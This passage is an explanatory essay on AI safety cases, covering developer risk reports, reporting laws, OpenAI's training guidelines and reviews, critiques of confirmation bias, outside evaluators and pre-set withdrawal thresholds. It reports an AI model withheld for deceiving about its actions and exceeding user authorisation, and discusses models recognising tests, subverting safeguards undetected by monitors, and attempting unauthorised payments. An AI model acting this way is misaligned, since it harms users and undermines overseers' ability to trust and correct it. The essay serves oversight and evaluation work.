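Developers have begun to publish documents that resemble parts of a safety case. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic produces a Risk Report every three to six months. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a report should include the threats Anthropic has considered, the evidence, the safeguards, an analysis of the remaining risk and a review of past decisions. It should also describe the total risk from Anthropic's models, even where competitors' models already create the same danger. Anthropic says it will work towards having outsiders review the reports, but it does not promise that they will.

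The law now requires some reporting too. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have almost identical provisions on the risks of models that companies use internally. Delaney and colleagues point out that both laws make a developer describe its plan for managing these risks and then follow it, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. They propose a common format based on three questions that a detective might ask about a suspect:

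- Means: could the model do serious damage if it tried?
- Motive: is there evidence that it would try?
- Opportunity: do its permissions and the company's monitoring leave it a chance to succeed?

Capability tests help to assess means. For motive, a company can report what the model did when testers gave it a tempting chance to misbehave, along with interpretability results and incidents in everyday use. For opportunity, it can report what the model has access to and how often monitors catch simulated attacks. Delaney and colleagues want companies to answer the same questions about employees who might steal or misuse a model. They recommend giving these answers to regulators in confidence, since describing the defences publicly could help a thief.

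Deliberate harm requires all three conditions, so the format works like a short event tree without numbers. Like other event trees, it is weaker if the conditions depend on one another. Companies tend to give more capable models more permissions, which increases means and opportunity together. A more capable model may also be better at hiding a motive. Delaney and colleagues exclude ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code from a model attempting too hard a task, so a company would need to cover those separately.

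### OpenAI's proposal

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's security incidents, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. The company wants the documentation for a training run to develop into a full safety case. But it described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines did not cover the use of models after training, inside or outside the company.

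The proposed safeguards include checking training tasks for ways to cheat, isolating the agents from the internet, and keeping records that agents cannot alter. Developers would also measure how often a model recognises tests, and halt a run if that rate passed a set level. Under the rules Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, staff should write down their objections before a run, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist should all approve it. The plan must also cover how to pause the run, how to return to an earlier version of the model, and what risks remain.

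By November, OpenAI had gone further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. At each stage, it evaluates both the model and the safeguards. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it knows less about how the model will behave. Once the model has wider access, the safety case depends more on the model's own good behaviour.

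A review of this kind can stop a release. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what the user had authorised. The decision is harder when tests find no problem but the safety case still has gaps. Mowshowitz considers the September guidelines a great improvement, but doubts that following all of them would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count every attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, including those a safeguard blocked.

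### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because an engineer who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would have the engineer look for ways the system could cause harm instead.

Her concern had a recent example. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Specialists had completed a safety case for the aircraft not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that they had missed the danger partly because they assumed that Nimrods, which had been flying for more than 30 years, were safe anyway. Many of those involved had come to treat the safety case as paperwork to support a conclusion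 that nobody seriously doubted.

An AI developer has similar reasons to expect a favourable answer. It has spent a great deal on the model, competitors are about to release theirs, and earlier versions may have caused no serious harm. It can also choose which evidence to present. If a flawed model passes 10 of 20 tests, the developer could build a persuasive safety case from those 10, and a reader who did not know about the 10 failures would have no reason to object.

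Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, as AI risks often are. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and a long document full of evidence might make people less likely to look for one.

Supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism and propose changes to how developers write them. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but make them much shorter and call them "risk cases". Developers can also require explicit counter-arguments, either to each claim, as in the search for defeaters, or to a whole training run, as with the written objections in OpenAI's guidelines. The people looking for defeaters need time and a reason to find them, and may stop after the easy ones if their bonus depends on releasing the model by a set date.

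Independent review addresses that problem more directly. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations. It describes the assessments as "complementing our safety cases". One of the organisations, Apollo Research, studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have done so during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

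The answer to the last question affects the other three. If a model can plan to subvert a safeguard without leaving detectable reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence. Treating the four answers as independent would make the combined case look stronger than it is.

The review's independence depends on its terms. Under those given in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Critics object that OpenAI decides too much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo can interview. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry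 it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Apollo's right to publish an unfavourable finding is a check on a biased safety case. But employees often know which tests failed and which objections their managers dismissed, so an assessor who meets only approved staff may never hear about the strongest defeaters.

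A developer can also state in advance what evidence would make it withdraw the safety case. Suppose the company with the payment agent claims that the agent tries to make an unauthorised payment on at most one invoice in 10,000. It could promise to suspend the agent if monitors record five or more attempts in any batch of 10,000 invoices. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, the company has only about a 0.4% chance of suspending the agent by mistake after a given batch. If the rate is ten times higher, the chance of suspending it is 97%. Without a threshold agreed beforehand, a manager who saw five attempts could easily excuse each one separately.

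Such a rule works only for events that are common enough to count, so it has to rely on warning signs and minor errors instead of severe failures. Someone also has to connect the warning to the rule, and no one at OpenAI did so before the July attack. A developer may also rewrite a condition once it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company can change at any time. If the developer had to give its conditions to a regulator or outside reviewer before deployment, it could still change them, but the regulator or reviewer would notice.
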